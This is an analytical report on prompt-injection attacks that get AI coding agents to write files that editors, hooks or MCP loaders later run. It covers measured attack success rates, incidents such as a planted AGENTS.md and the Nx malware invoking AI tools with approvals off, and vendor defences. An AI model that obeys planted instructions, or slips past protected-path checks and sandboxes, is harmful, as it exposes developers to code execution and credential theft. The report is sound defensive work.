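The planted instructions in *Your AI, My Shell* were unrelated to the developer's request. *Cuckoo Attack*, the 2025 test of nine agent-editor pairings, used planted instructions that were hard to tell apart from the request. In its main demonstration, the attacker has altered the installation guide for an MCP server, and the user asks the agent to install that server, a task that already requires editing the MCP configuration.

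The tests were demonstrations, so they don't give a success rate, but they show how little the user had to approve. With automatic approval on, most pairings needed no approval from the user. With it off, they needed between one and five approvals. Cline displayed up to four prompts, only one of which concerned the harmful change. The models rejected some openly malicious requests but accepted similar ones that seemed to be part of the installation.

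In the paper's survey, most respondents were very willing to let an agent make such edits. The main text reports 124 respondents and the appendix reports 112, with no explanation for the difference. The researchers mixed six questions about configuration files with seven about unrelated tasks to keep respondents from guessing the survey's purpose.

The survey also covered automatic approval. Sixty-four respondents used it, a little over half by either count of the total. Of these, 49 understood the risk, and 44 of those 49 said they would or might keep using automatic approval. The permissive settings in *Your AI, My Shell* were therefore close to the way many people work, at least among the developers and academics who answered.

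### How newer models score

Well-known attacks now fail much more often. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) also tested text planted in rule files, in this case to get agents to use a fake software package. Standard injection methods were "largely ineffective" on average, but an attack designed for this purpose kept a high success rate.

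In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made over 271,000 attack attempts on 13 models, in coding and other tasks. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%. To count as a success, an attack had to cause a harmful action and hide itself from the user. *Your AI, My Shell* did not require concealment, which partly explains why its success rates were higher.

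Gray Swan, the security firm that organised the competition, maintains a benchmark built from attacks in its contests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reports results on this benchmark. After 15 attempts, attackers had succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.3% of coding cases and 1.0% of all cases. They had succeeded in 9.2% of all cases against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and in between 24% and 53% against most others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test.

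Other vendors' figures are harder to use. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% on resisting instructions in outside content. That implies a failure rate of nearly 3%, but the figure isn't specific to coding agents. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.2 didn't separate coding from other uses, and that Google published only relative improvements for Gemini 3.

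Success rates are higher when researchers fit the planted text to the task. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested three coding agents on repositories containing planted text. In one task, the user asked the agent to set up the project's environment, and the text was in a configuration file. In another, the user asked it to run the tests, and the text was in a test file. The researchers phrased each request in four ways, and the table shows the range of success rates.

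| Agent and model | Text in a configuration file | Text in a test file |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 17.5–37.5% | 40.0–51.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 12.5–32.5% | 37.5–45.0% |
| OpenCode with GPT-5.4 | 8.6–17.1% | 11.8–17.6% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 5.4–14.3% | 10.0–13.2% |

Judging by the percentages, each figure comes from only about 40 runs, so a gap of a few points means little. When Codex and OpenCode both use GPT-5.4, the gap between them is much larger, which again suggests that the harness makes the difference. With the plainest wording of the request, the agents raised an alert more often about text in the configuration file (20% to 39% of runs) than about text in the test file (3% to 10%). They may be more suspicious of configuration files, but not enough to make those files safe.

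In the hardest published test for coding agents, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts per scenario against newer ones. Anthropic reports that, without its filters for planted text, the attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts on Fable 5.1, 2.68% on Opus 5 and 0.3% on Sonnet 5. With the filters, the rate for Fable 5.1 fell to 2.05%. Anthropic calls the set-up deliberately permissive because a real attacker would know less about the target and risk detection with each attempt.

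Fable 5.1 did worst, which is surprising because it is the most capable of the three. One possible reason is that Anthropic's safeguards pass some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. paddo (2026) writes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests happened on this fallback model. The fallback can't explain the Gray Swan benchmark, where four of the five successes were against Fable 5.1 itself. If it explains the coding test, the 9.26% reflects the weakness of Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1 users would still be exposed to it.

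An agent that resists every attempt in one test can still fail when someone tries a different attack. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test, according to VentureBeat. Heaton's *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (2026) describes a case from later that year in which an outside firm working for Anthropic recorded no successes in 720 runs against Claude Code's auto mode, but Johann Rehberger then succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of targeted attempts.

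The 2025 rates are therefore out of date for blunt instructions like those in *Your AI, My Shell*. None of the newer studies repeats its 314 tests, so the exact drop is unknown, but against the best-defended models a known attack now succeeds in a few per cent of attempts at most. An attacker who adapts the text to the task can still realistically expect to succeed in 10% to 50% of attempts against some agents that were current in 2026. Newer publications also still repeat the older range. For example, *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) gives success rates of 41% to 84%, which come from the 2025 experiment.

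### What repeated exposure does to a small risk

Even a low rate can add up, because an agent may read many pieces of outside text in a week. Let p be the chance that one encounter with hostile text leads to a successful attack. If encounters are independent, the chance of at least one success in n encounters is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding each time an agent encounters a planted instruction, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent encounters is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the chance per encounter is 0.1%, the result is about 10%. An attack succeeds only if the agent writes the planted code and that code later runs, so the success rate is lower than the rate at which the model obeys.

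Encounters are independent if the outcome of one doesn't help predict the outcome of the next. Some published tests let us check this because they give both the success rate per attempt and the result after many attempts. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder. The others come from Anthropic's coding test without filters, where the measured figure is the share of the 40 scenarios with at least one success.

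| Model | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 200 | 99.6% | 67.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 200 | nearly 100% | 77.5% |

The formula's prediction is too high every time, and the error grows with the number of attempts. This is probably because successes cluster in certain scenarios. Suppose an attack works half the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average success rate is 5%, so the formula predicts that 100 attempts at a scenario will almost always produce at least one success, but they will do so in only one scenario out of ten.

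If a developer's agent reads the same planted file every day and the model reliably ignores that text, a hundred readings add almost nothing to the risk. If attacks succeed in 1% of encounters on average, but the rate varies from one situation to another, the chance of at least one success in 100 encounters lies somewhere between 1% and 63%. The chance is nearer 63% when the agent meets many unrelated attacks.

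Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who sees an attempt fail can rewrite the text, so p rises over time. Outcomes may also be linked across developers, since thousands of people use the same version of the same agent. If 1,000 agents read a planted page and the average success rate is 1%, the expected number of successes is ten, but the actual number could be zero or several hundred. Switching models may not help much. In the competition, attacks that beat the most robust models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time.

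The value of n is even less certain than that of p. It counts only hostile text, and most text that addresses an agent isn't hostile. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of hidden text on GitHub written for AI systems, found that the most common use of such text was by project owners steering their own agents. A developer's agent may therefore read a hundred repositories without encountering an attack.

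## Has the flaw been used in real attacks?

As of 5 December 2026, no public investigation had confirmed an attack in which planted text led a coding agent to write an execution-sensitive file that an outside program then ran, although one case from October 2026 came close. Attackers have written the same kinds of files many times by other means, and readers can easily mistake news of those attacks for evidence that attackers are exploiting this flaw.

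Reports tend to merge three different events:

- planted text leads an agent to write an execution-sensitive file;
- malware that is already running writes agent hooks or editor tasks so that it will run again;
- an agent damages a file by mistake.

*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026), for example, treats malicious skills, hijacked sessions and rogue agents as one pattern. Grouping them is reasonable for general advice to distrust agents, but they need different remedies. Restricting the agent's file-write tool doesn't stop malware that writes to the disk directly.

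### The file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security, a company that monitors AI agents, stopped the coding agent Codex from installing a known malicious package on a customer's machine. The company's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, traces the attempt to an instruction file in the Downloads folder. Codex reads such a file when it starts and follows it as guidance for the project. Nobody knew how the file had got into the folder.

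In *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, David (2026) reports that the attacker's text looked like routine engineering guidelines except for a section near the end, which asked Codex to register a new tool server in its own settings. Those settings apply to every folder on the machine. Codex starts these servers when it launches, and this one would have installed the package. An agent that complied would be writing an execution-sensitive file for an outside reader, as in the Kiro and Copilot research.

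The company says it blocked the install before any code ran, so this was only an attempted attack, even if the agent had already changed its settings. When the researchers ran the attacker's file in an isolated virtual machine, the attack worked in more than 90% of attempts. Most of those tests used a harmless program in place of the malicious package, which the researchers ran only once. It's unclear what the package would have done to the customer. David notes that it belongs to a campaign that delivers malware to Windows, but the planted instructions relied on a part of macOS.

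Forever Security built a web page that can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click. David reports that the news site BleepingComputer tested the page and found that Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without a prompt, while Brave showed a prompt first. It is unknown whether the real attacker used this method.

KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) points out that Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents and that nobody has independently checked its figures. One figure is hard to interpret. The company writes that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder, but its summary for managers says that half of the companies it measured had employees using such assistants at all. Both versions apparently count companies rather than employees, so a large firm could be included because of a single employee.

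Some of the largest numbers in the news come from researchers, not attackers. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Agentjacking* described how researchers at the company Tenet planted fake error reports in Sentry, a service that collects software errors. When a developer asked an agent to fix the open errors, the agent ran Tenet's command. This worked in 85% of controlled tests. Tenet also counted 2,388 exposed organisations, where an attacker could have tried the same thing, but this doesn't mean that anyone had. The agent ran the command directly, without writing a file for another program to run.

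### The Nx compromise

Nx is a popular tool for building JavaScript projects. On 26 August 2025, attackers used a stolen token to publish malicious versions of it on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. The case often appears in accounts of attacks on coding agents because the malware called AI tools and altered shell startup files, which sounds a lot like the flaw.

Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, an early investigation for the security company StepSecurity, found that a script in the package ran as soon as npm installed the package. The script looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. It started them with their approval prompts switched off and asked them to search the disk for sensitive files and list their locations in a text file. The script changed the startup files separately, without using an agent.

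The added startup line tried to shut down the computer whenever the user opened a terminal. The Nx maintainers, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), said the system would first ask for the user's password and shut down only if the user entered it. Kurmi describes the startup change as partly a way for the malware to persist, but the line didn't restart the malware.

The script was already running with the developer's privileges when it called the AI tools, so it could write to any file the developer could. A protected path in the agent would have made no difference. Where the calls succeeded, the tools saved the attackers from writing their own file search. In *S1ngularity*, the project's own account, Strumpflohner (2025) says only that the malware attempted to use the tools.

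Strumpflohner also explains how the attackers got the token. One of Nx's CI workflows checked the titles of proposed changes and ran commands that an attacker had put in a title. Outside text became a command here too, but through an ordinary programming mistake, with no language model involved.

Strumpflohner says the malicious versions were available for four hours, while Kurmi says just over five. Kurmi's timeline suggests that they chose different end points. The first malicious version appeared at 22:32 UTC, npm removed the affected versions at 02:44, and Nx cut off the compromised account at 03:52.

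Some developers ran the malware without installing Nx. Several versions of the project's VS Code extension downloaded and ran the latest release of Nx when the editor activated them, to check its version number, much as Cursor's Python extension ran interpreters to check theirs.

The stolen credentials then led to a second wave of attacks. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) counts more than 400 affected users and organisations and more than 5,500 private repositories that the attackers made public.

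### Worms that plant hooks and tasks

In 2026, several worms (malware that copies itself) used agent and editor configuration to persist. Each stole a developer's credentials and used them to infect other packages or repositories. The table draws on Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents*, SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code*, Fogel's *Your agents answer to Hades* (2026), Antipov's *Заражает Claude, Cursor и VS Code через поддельный MCP-сервер* (2026), and WorkOS's *The npm worm that installs itself into your coding agent* (2026).

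| Worm | Reported | What it planted | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini Shai-Hulud | Spring 2026 | A Claude Code hook that runs at session start, and a VS Code task that runs when the folder opens | Sonar |
| Miasma | June 2026 | Seven configuration files, for Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor, VS Code and three package managers | SafeDep |
| Hades | June 2026 | Configuration for Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and VS Code, in every repository the victim could change | Fogel |
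| SANDWORM_MODE | July 2026 | A fake MCP server for Claude, Cursor and VS Code | Antipov |
| A further Shai-Hulud wave | August 2026 | Five files, including agent hooks and editor tasks, in every branch it could reach | WorkOS |

At least some of these five attacks are related. Fogel describes Hades as the latest in a line that includes Miasma and Shai-Hulud, and WorkOS places the August worm in the same family.

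According to Sonar, the planted hook and task both reran the credential-stealing malware and searched the disk for more projects to infect. Backslash Security found that the worm kept the VS Code task's script in Claude Code's folder, so someone checking only the editor's folder would have missed it. When the worm committed its files to a shared repository, it could also reach everyone else working in that repository, including colleagues who had trusted the folder months earlier.

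Fogel writes that Hades reached 73 Microsoft repositories in June. The August wave began on the 4th, when someone took over the GitHub account behind a package called keyv. Citing The Register, Heaton (2026) reports in *The worm you catch by opening a file* that this wave involved 444 packages with about two billion combined monthly downloads. That figure measures the packages' normal traffic, not infected machines. These accounts come from companies and commentators outside the affected projects, so their figures are less reliable than those for Nx, where the project's own report supports the main facts.

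None of the worms needed an agent with broad write permission, because the attackers wrote the files using malware or stolen credentials. But the worms show that the other half of the flaw, the automatic running of hooks and folder-open tasks, is dangerous outside demonstrations, which a vendor could have disputed before 2026. The attackers chose these files because the programs that read them will run an attacker's code on real developers' machines.

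Attackers can also distribute malware under an agent's name without using the agent itself. On 29 October 2026, a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension was available in Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). Hall (2026), in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, reports that the copy set up lasting remote access through SSH. An editor extension runs with the user's privileges, so the attackers did not need to manipulate a model.

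### Damage by mistake

In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent corrupted and deleted an MCP settings file by mistake. Losing the file stopped the servers it listed from starting. A mistake is more likely to have this result than to cause an unwanted program to run, because the agent would have to write a valid entry with the wrong command in it.

An accident like that would probably never appear in a security database, because there is no attacker to investigate and the developer would see a broken or oddly behaving project and fix it.

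### What the official records can show

The US cybersecurity agency CISA adds its own assessment to many CVE records, including a field for exploitation. GCVE lists this field as "none" for CVE-2026-10591, the Kiro tasks flaw, which means CISA had no evidence of attacks and knew of no public demonstration code. CISA also judged that the attack couldn't be automated, but that a successful attack would give the attacker total control of the affected software.

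CISA's exploitation assessment is dated 16:08 UTC on 2 June 2026, 34 minutes after AWS published the record. AWS corrected the record in October, but the assessment still had its June date. It therefore shows that CISA knew of no attacks on the day of publication, but gives almost no information about the months since.

The same record includes a forecast from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a statistical model that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. On 27 October, it gave the Kiro flaw a 0.83% chance, higher than about 57% of scored vulnerabilities. The model learns largely from attacks that security sensors detect, so it may underestimate the likelihood of a kind they rarely detect.

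CISA also keeps a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which many organisations use to decide what to patch first. It lists only flaws that have a CVE number, so it could not include the two Kiro findings for which AWS issued no CVE, even if attackers were using them. Nor could it include the worms' hooks and tasks themselves, because they rely on features that work as their vendors intended. Abuse of execution-sensitive files could therefore be widespread even if a search of the catalogue found nothing.

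### Why an attack could go unnoticed

Developers sometimes ask an agent to edit a tasks file, and editors start commands all day, so neither event is suspicious alone. To recognise an attack, someone would have to connect the two and trace the edit back to the text that caused it.

Security scanners can miss these files. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes a malicious tasks file in a project presented as a coding challenge. Somebody submitted the file to VirusTotal, Google's file-scanning service, on 19 March 2026, and no security engine flagged it for several days. Google linked it to a hacking group it tracks. Another file, which contained instructions for stealing user data, went undetected for nearly two months. Such files are often valid settings or plain English, so a scanner that looks for known malicious code finds nothing to match. The article promotes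 Google's own AI-based scanner, but the detection dates don't depend on how well that product works.

Forever Security's alert came from the last step of the attack, when the agent tried to install a package already listed as malware. A new package might not have set off the alert, and then nobody would have looked for the instruction file.

Investigators can also find an attack but misclassify it. A malicious task looks the same on disk whether an agent, a worm or a colleague's commit put it there. Only the agent's session log, or another record of which program wrote the file, would show which one did. Without such a record, the investigator will probably report an ordinary malware infection.

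How much we can infer from the lack of public reports depends on the chance d that any one attack is both noticed and correctly explained in public. If N independent attacks have taken place, the chance that none has been reported is (1 − d)ᴺ. If d is 1%, for example, the chance of no reports is about 61% after 50 attacks but less than 1% after 500. The true value of d is unknown, but for any plausible value, the lack of reports is better evidence against mass exploitation than against a few targeted attacks.

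Attackers may also have easier methods. Someone with a stolen GitHub token can commit a malicious task directly, and it will be there whenever a developer opens the project. Planted text works only if it reaches an agent, the model follows it, and the harness doesn't protect the path it targets. It is therefore most useful to an attacker who has no credentials and wants access to one particular developer's machine. Such an attack would affect few people and leave investigators little evidence.

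## What do protected paths and approval prompts stop?

Most vendors have patched the flaw the way AWS did in Kiro, with a list of protected paths that the file-write tool can modify only after the user approves. The list stops a malicious write if the file is on it, the agent uses that tool, and the user reads the approval prompt and refuses. How often these conditions hold varies considerably between products.

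### How Kiro's list works

AWS documents eight patterns for Kiro, with two ways of matching them:

- "Path contains" patterns match anywhere in a file's path. They are .vscode/, vscode~, .git/, git~ and .code-workspace.
- "Exact basename" patterns match only if the last part of the path is identical. They are .git, mcp.json and .kiroignore (the file that limits what the agent may read).

Kiro asks before writing to a path if the path contains any pattern from the first group or if its last part is in the second group. The table applies this rule to some sample paths. Both mcp.json examples come from AWS, and the other results follow from the patterns.

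| Path | Prompt? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| .vscode/tasks.json | Yes | The path contains .vscode/ |
| packages/web/.vscode/settings.json | Yes | The folder can be at any depth |
| .git/hooks/pre-commit | Yes | The path contains .git/ |
| project/mcp.json | Yes | The last part is exactly mcp.json |
| mcp.json.bak | No | The last part is longer than the pattern |
| .mcp.json | No | The leading dot makes it a different name |
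| .github/workflows/deploy.yml | No | .github/ doesn't contain .git/ |
| package.json | No | It fits none of the patterns |

Kiro's list doesn't need to cover mcp.json.bak, because no program reads the file under that name, as long as Kiro checks the new name if the agent later renames the file. The other three omissions matter more. Claude Code reads .mcp.json to determine which tool servers to start, so if a developer uses both products in a project, Kiro's list would leave Claude Code's server configuration unprotected. The workflow runs on the build server after a push. The package.json file can hold commands that a JavaScript package manager runs when someone installs or builds the project.

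The broad .vscode/ pattern also matches files that don't launch anything, such as a project's list of recommended extensions. An occasional unnecessary prompt is better than having to name every dangerous file in the folder. AWS says the two patterns with a tilde cover backup and lock files. They should also match the short alternative names that Windows can give these folders, which is a sensible precaution because Cursor once had to fix a check that missed some Windows spellings.

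AWS's list probably reflects Kiro 0.x, because the same page still explains the trusted-command system, which version 1.0 replaced, according to Kiro's *Capability-based permissions*. Kiro's *Permissions*, updated on 18 November 2026, lists different built-in rules. Kiro now blocks the agent from writing to Kiro's own settings folders or to .kiroignore. It always asks about .git, .vscode and .code-workspace files, and about its own folders for hooks, custom agents, workflows and Powers. In an untrusted workspace, it also asks about several other folders, including those for skills and project instructions.

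The new rules have no general entry for mcp.json. Kiro's own MCP configuration is better protected than before because it is in the settings folders, where the agent can no longer write even with the user's consent. But the old pattern also covered other products' mcp.json files, such as the one in Cursor's project folder, and the new rules protect those less.

### Before or after the write

In both of Kiro's older modes, Autopilot and supervised, the agent writes changes to disk without waiting for the user to agree. AWS's comparison of the two says supervised mode has a review step "before changes are applied", which a reader could easily take to mean that the changes stay in memory until the user accepts them. A turn can include many tool calls, so a changed file may be on disk for several minutes before anyone looks at it.

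For a file edit, the protected-path prompt is therefore the only check before the write. If the user declines, the file stays unchanged and the agent continues with the rest of the task.

Whether a later review is enough depends on how soon an outside program acts on the changed file. A careful review in the evening would catch a malicious task set to run when the developer opens the folder the next morning. But if the product reloads an MCP file as soon as it is saved, the attacker's program may already have copied credentials or changed files that the review doesn't track by the time the review takes place.

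VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes* has a similar warning about checkpoints, the snapshots that let a user return a project to an earlier state. Restoring one doesn't undo finished commands or network requests already sent.

Ordinary source code can also run before review. Many web developers keep a local server running that reloads the program whenever a source file changes. Cursor's *Agent Security* warns that this might run the agent's changes before the developer can review them. A list of protected paths can't help here, because the developer asked the agent to write that code. Turning off automatic reloading while the agent works would help, but it would be less convenient.

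The review screen can also be incomplete. VS Code's list of pending edits covers only changes made with supported editing tools, so it omits changes made by terminal commands or scripts. Kiro's supervised review has the same limit.

### Why vendors start with a list

A list of protected paths is easy to add because the vendor only has to build a text comparison into one tool, without changing the model, the operating system or the outside programs that read the files. AWS shipped its fix for the tasks file 37 days after Cymulate's report. The regular version of VS Code began requiring confirmation for sensitive edits in the release that GitHub (2025) announced in September 2025, 74 days after Rehberger reported the Copilot flaw.

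The check is also predictable because its result depends on the path, and an attacker can't change that result by rewording the planted text. This makes it a useful second barrier behind a model that resists most attacks but occasionally follows planted instructions.

A short list of protected paths can cover the most dangerous triggers. Editor tasks, Git hooks and MCP servers can all start without the developer deciding to run anything. Agents seldom need to edit the files that define them, so protecting those files adds few prompts. Build scripts and source code are harder to protect but easier to review.

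Kiro's eight patterns cover four of the nine kinds of execution-sensitive file catalogued earlier: Git configuration, Git hooks, editor tasks and MCP configuration. Those four include most of the files in the published attacks on Kiro, so the patterns were a good first patch.

### What other vendors protect

The table compares the documented rules of six products, counting VS Code with Copilot as one. The Codex rules are from May 2026 and the Gemini CLI rules from August, so either may have changed since.

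| Product | What it protects | Do the rules cover shell commands? | What switches them off |
|---|---|---|---|
| VS Code with Copilot | Files that match a list of patterns, which the user can change | Not reliably | "Allow all", global auto-approval, or a saved approval for that file |
| Claude Code | Git, editor, shell, package-manager and MCP configuration, and its own settings | Partly, for simple file commands it recognises | Bypass mode; in auto mode a classifier decides |
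| Cursor | Editor settings and other configuration files | Yes, for commands in its sandbox | "Run Everything" removes the sandbox and the classifier |
| Codex | The .git, .agents and .codex folders | Yes, through the operating system | Full-access mode |
| Gemini CLI | No special list; it asks before writes by default | It asks before shell commands by default | "Yolo" mode for everything, "autoEdit" for some writes |
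| Kiro 1.x | Git and editor configuration, and its own folders | Only with its command sandbox on | No user rule, except in Kiro's cloud sandbox |

Anthropic publishes by far the longest list of protected paths. In September 2026 it had ten folders and 37 named files, including shell startup files and the configuration of several build tools. It covers six of the nine kinds in the catalogue and part of a seventh, leaving out CI workflows, virtual environments and package.json. By November, Anthropic had added more entries, including folders of add-on code that Claude Code reloads and runs when a file in them changes. The list has to grow because every new feature that automatically loads a file creates another path to protect.

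How Claude Code handles a write to a protected path depends on its mode. According to Anthropic, it prompts the user in manual and accept-edits modes, refuses the write in a mode meant for unattended runs, and allows it in bypass mode. In auto mode, which is the default, it sends the write to the classifier, so a developer who never changes the mode may never see a prompt about a protected file.

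The classifier doesn't receive the results of tool calls, which keeps text planted in a file or web page from reaching it directly. As a model, it can still misjudge an action, and Anthropic doesn't claim that auto mode guarantees safety. Users who want a firm rule can start Claude Code in a restricted mode, where the classifier can't approve these writes, or add a deny rule.

Users can change VS Code's list of protected files in its settings. An example in the documentation automatically approves all edits except those to JSON files in .vscode folders and to files named .env, which usually hold secrets. A team could add package.json to the list with one line. But according to VS Code, sessions that work in a separate worktree always use the "Allow all" level, which runs every tool call without confirmation. A developer who chooses a worktree to keep the agent's changes separate would therefore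 lose the prompt for sensitive edits, even though the worktree still shares its Git hooks with the main repository.

Codex has the shortest list of protected paths and the firmest enforcement. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes three folders that the operating system makes read-only for the agent, including their contents. The folders stay read-only even if a user turns off all approval prompts, because the sandbox enforces the limit. Only the full-access setting removes it.

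The three folders don't include .vscode or other agents' settings, so editor tasks and Claude Code's hooks aren't protected. OpenAI also writes that two of the three, .agents and .codex, are protected when they exist as folders. That leaves open whether an agent could create a missing one, a gap Anthropic had to close in Claude Code's sandbox.

Cursor has separate rules for file edits and terminal commands. Its agent may change workspace files without approval, except for configuration files. For terminal commands in the sandbox, Cursor's *Run Modes* lists Git's configuration and hooks, the .vscode folder and Cursor's own sensitive files as protected. If a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent can ask to rerun it outside, and in the recommended mode a classifier decides whether to allow that.

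Gemini CLI's *Policy engine* lists no protected paths. By default, Gemini CLI asks for approval before every write, so such a list would matter only if the user relaxed that default. In autoEdit mode, some writes go through without a prompt, and Google documents no exception for sensitive files. Users can add one, since a rule can match a tool call's inputs, including the path. If a rule requires asking the user during an unattended run, Gemini CLI refuses the call, which is the safer choice when nobody is there to answer.

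### Files the list leaves out

The UT Austin lecture *Agent permissions* notes that a list "cannot block what it does not match". None of the lists above includes package.json, although its danger is known. Docker, which makes software for running programs in containers, groups it with Git hooks and editor tasks among the workspace files that an agent can change, and notes that some of these files execute code. The data company Snowflake advises users of its coding agent to tighten automatic approval for package.json and build scripts.

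Vendors have a reason to leave package.json off the list of protected paths. An agent edits the file whenever it adds a library or renames a build step, both routine requests. If each edit triggered a prompt, users would see prompts often, nearly always for harmless changes, and would learn to approve them without reading.

With a finer rule, the harness could let the agent add a library to the file without asking but require approval to change the file's commands. This would remove many of the needless prompts, though a new library can also run code when someone installs it. The harness would have to parse each such file's format, so the fix would no longer be simple. The documentation for the six products describes no such rule.

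### Other routes to the same file

A check in the file-write tool applies only to that tool, and an agent usually has other ways to change a file, such as the shell tool. Kiro 0.x approved commands by comparing their opening words with a list of trusted prefixes, and AWS warned that this check didn't analyse command chains or special characters. A user who trusted a family of commands could therefore have allowed one that changed a protected file.

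Kiro 1.x splits a compound command into its parts and checks each one. If it can't parse a command well enough, it usually blocks the command and tells the agent to rewrite it, so the user doesn't have to approve something Kiro couldn't check. This is an improvement, but Kiro's rules about which files the agent may write apply to shell commands only when the user has turned on its command sandbox.

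VS Code has an experimental feature that tries to recognise commands that write files. By default it asks for approval only if the file is outside the workspace, but most execution-sensitive project files are inside it. Microsoft warns that this detection is limited, and describes automatic approval of terminal commands as "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". Cursor describes its list of allowed commands in similar terms.

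Checking commands is hard because a harness has to predict what a shell will do with them, and shell languages are large and irregular. Exploit Intel (2026) records one such flaw in Claude Code before version 2.0.74. Claude Code parsed one piece of syntax in Zsh, a common shell, incorrectly, so an attacker who could add text to what the agent read could make it write outside the working folder without an approval prompt. The flaw was in the command check, so a longer list of protected paths wouldn't have prevented it.

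A permission can cover less than its name suggests. In Copilot's command-line version, an option called "write" controls whether tools may modify files, but GitHub's *Configure Copilot CLI* explains that it excludes shell commands. If a user denies "write" but allows the shell, the agent can still change files through shell commands. Tool servers connected through MCP may also provide their own functions for changing files.

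### What the user sees and approves

Once a prompt appears, the user decides based on what it shows. The prompt can name one file while the agent writes to another, as Wiz found in six assistants. Even an accurate prompt can fail to help if the harmful command is hidden in a change the user asked for, as in *Cuckoo Attack*. VS Code advises users to check a tool call's inputs as well as the agent's explanation, since planted text may have shaped the explanation too.

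One approval can also cover later writes that nobody sees. When Claude Code requests approval to edit a file in the project's .claude folder, it can offer to allow all edits to that folder for the rest of the session. A user who accepts to make one harmless change also allows any edit to the folder that a planted instruction causes later. VS Code can store an approval for a file permanently. For execution-sensitive files, approving one edit at a time is much safer.

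The best measurement of how people answer is still Anthropic's experiment, in which 13.6% of the testers refused a plainly dangerous command. If developers treated protected-path prompts the same way, the prompt would stop about one attack in seven. Suppose a model follows a planted instruction in 10% of encounters. The prompt would then reduce the success rate from 10% to about 8.6%:

0.10 × (1 − 0.136) = 0.086

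The result is 8.3% with the refusal rate from early in a session (about 17%) and 9.5% with the rate after fifty or more prompts (about 5%). Frequent prompts therefore remove most of the small benefit each one has.

None of these figures comes from prompts about protected files, where the refusal rate could be higher or lower. Users may read a prompt more carefully if they see it once a month than if it is the thirtieth that day, which would raise the rate, but a change to a settings file looks less alarming than the command in the experiment, which could lower it.

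AWS and Anthropic both now offer a mode in which a model approves routine actions. In AWS's Kiro, the built-in prompts about .git, .vscode and similar paths still go to the user, who should see few others. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier decides on protected paths too. If users really refuse only 5% to 17% of dangerous requests, even a mediocre classifier could do better. But Rehberger's targeted attacks on auto mode succeeded more often than not, so it isn't clear that the classifier protects better than a user does against an attacker who has studied it.

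For files that an agent almost never needs to change, the vendor can refuse the write, as Kiro now does for its own settings. The user then has to edit those files by hand, which is rarely necessary and takes a minute or two. Refusing writes wouldn't work for package.json, which agents often have good reason to edit. For files like that, it is more promising to limit what their commands can reach when they run.

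## Can a sandbox prevent the later execution?

A sandbox can stop an agent from writing an execution-sensitive file if its rules cover that file. If the write succeeds, the sandbox has no effect on a program outside it that later runs the file. Developers can partly address this with stricter write rules, or by having the agent work on a copy of the project and importing only the changes they have reviewed.

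### How the operating system limits writes

A sandbox restricts a command as it runs, so it doesn't have to predict what the command will do, as a harness that checks the command's text does. According to OpenAI, the operating system launches the command with reduced permissions, and every process the command starts inherits them. If a harmless-looking build script tries to change a file outside the permitted folders, the system refuses the write. Because these limits apply to any command the model runs, Anthropic can let sandboxed commands run without approval prompts.

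On Linux, Claude Code and Codex both use a program called bubblewrap, which gives a command its own view of the disk. Codex builds this view by making the whole filesystem read-only, then making the workspace writable, then making protected folders such as .git read-only again.

On macOS, both products use Seatbelt, Apple's framework for checking each operation against a written profile. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (2026) gives a simplified version of the Codex profile. It first denies everything, then allows reading any file and writing in the project folder, and finally denies all network access and writes to .git and .codex.

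Anthropic offers a sandbox runtime, a package that confines all of Claude Code rather than only its shell commands. macOS checks the runtime's rules at each write, so they also cover repositories created during the session. On Linux, the runtime builds its list of blocked paths once, at launch. Anthropic says this list reliably covers the top level of the project but misses anything created later, such as a newly cloned repository. It therefore advises users to review whatever an unattended session created.

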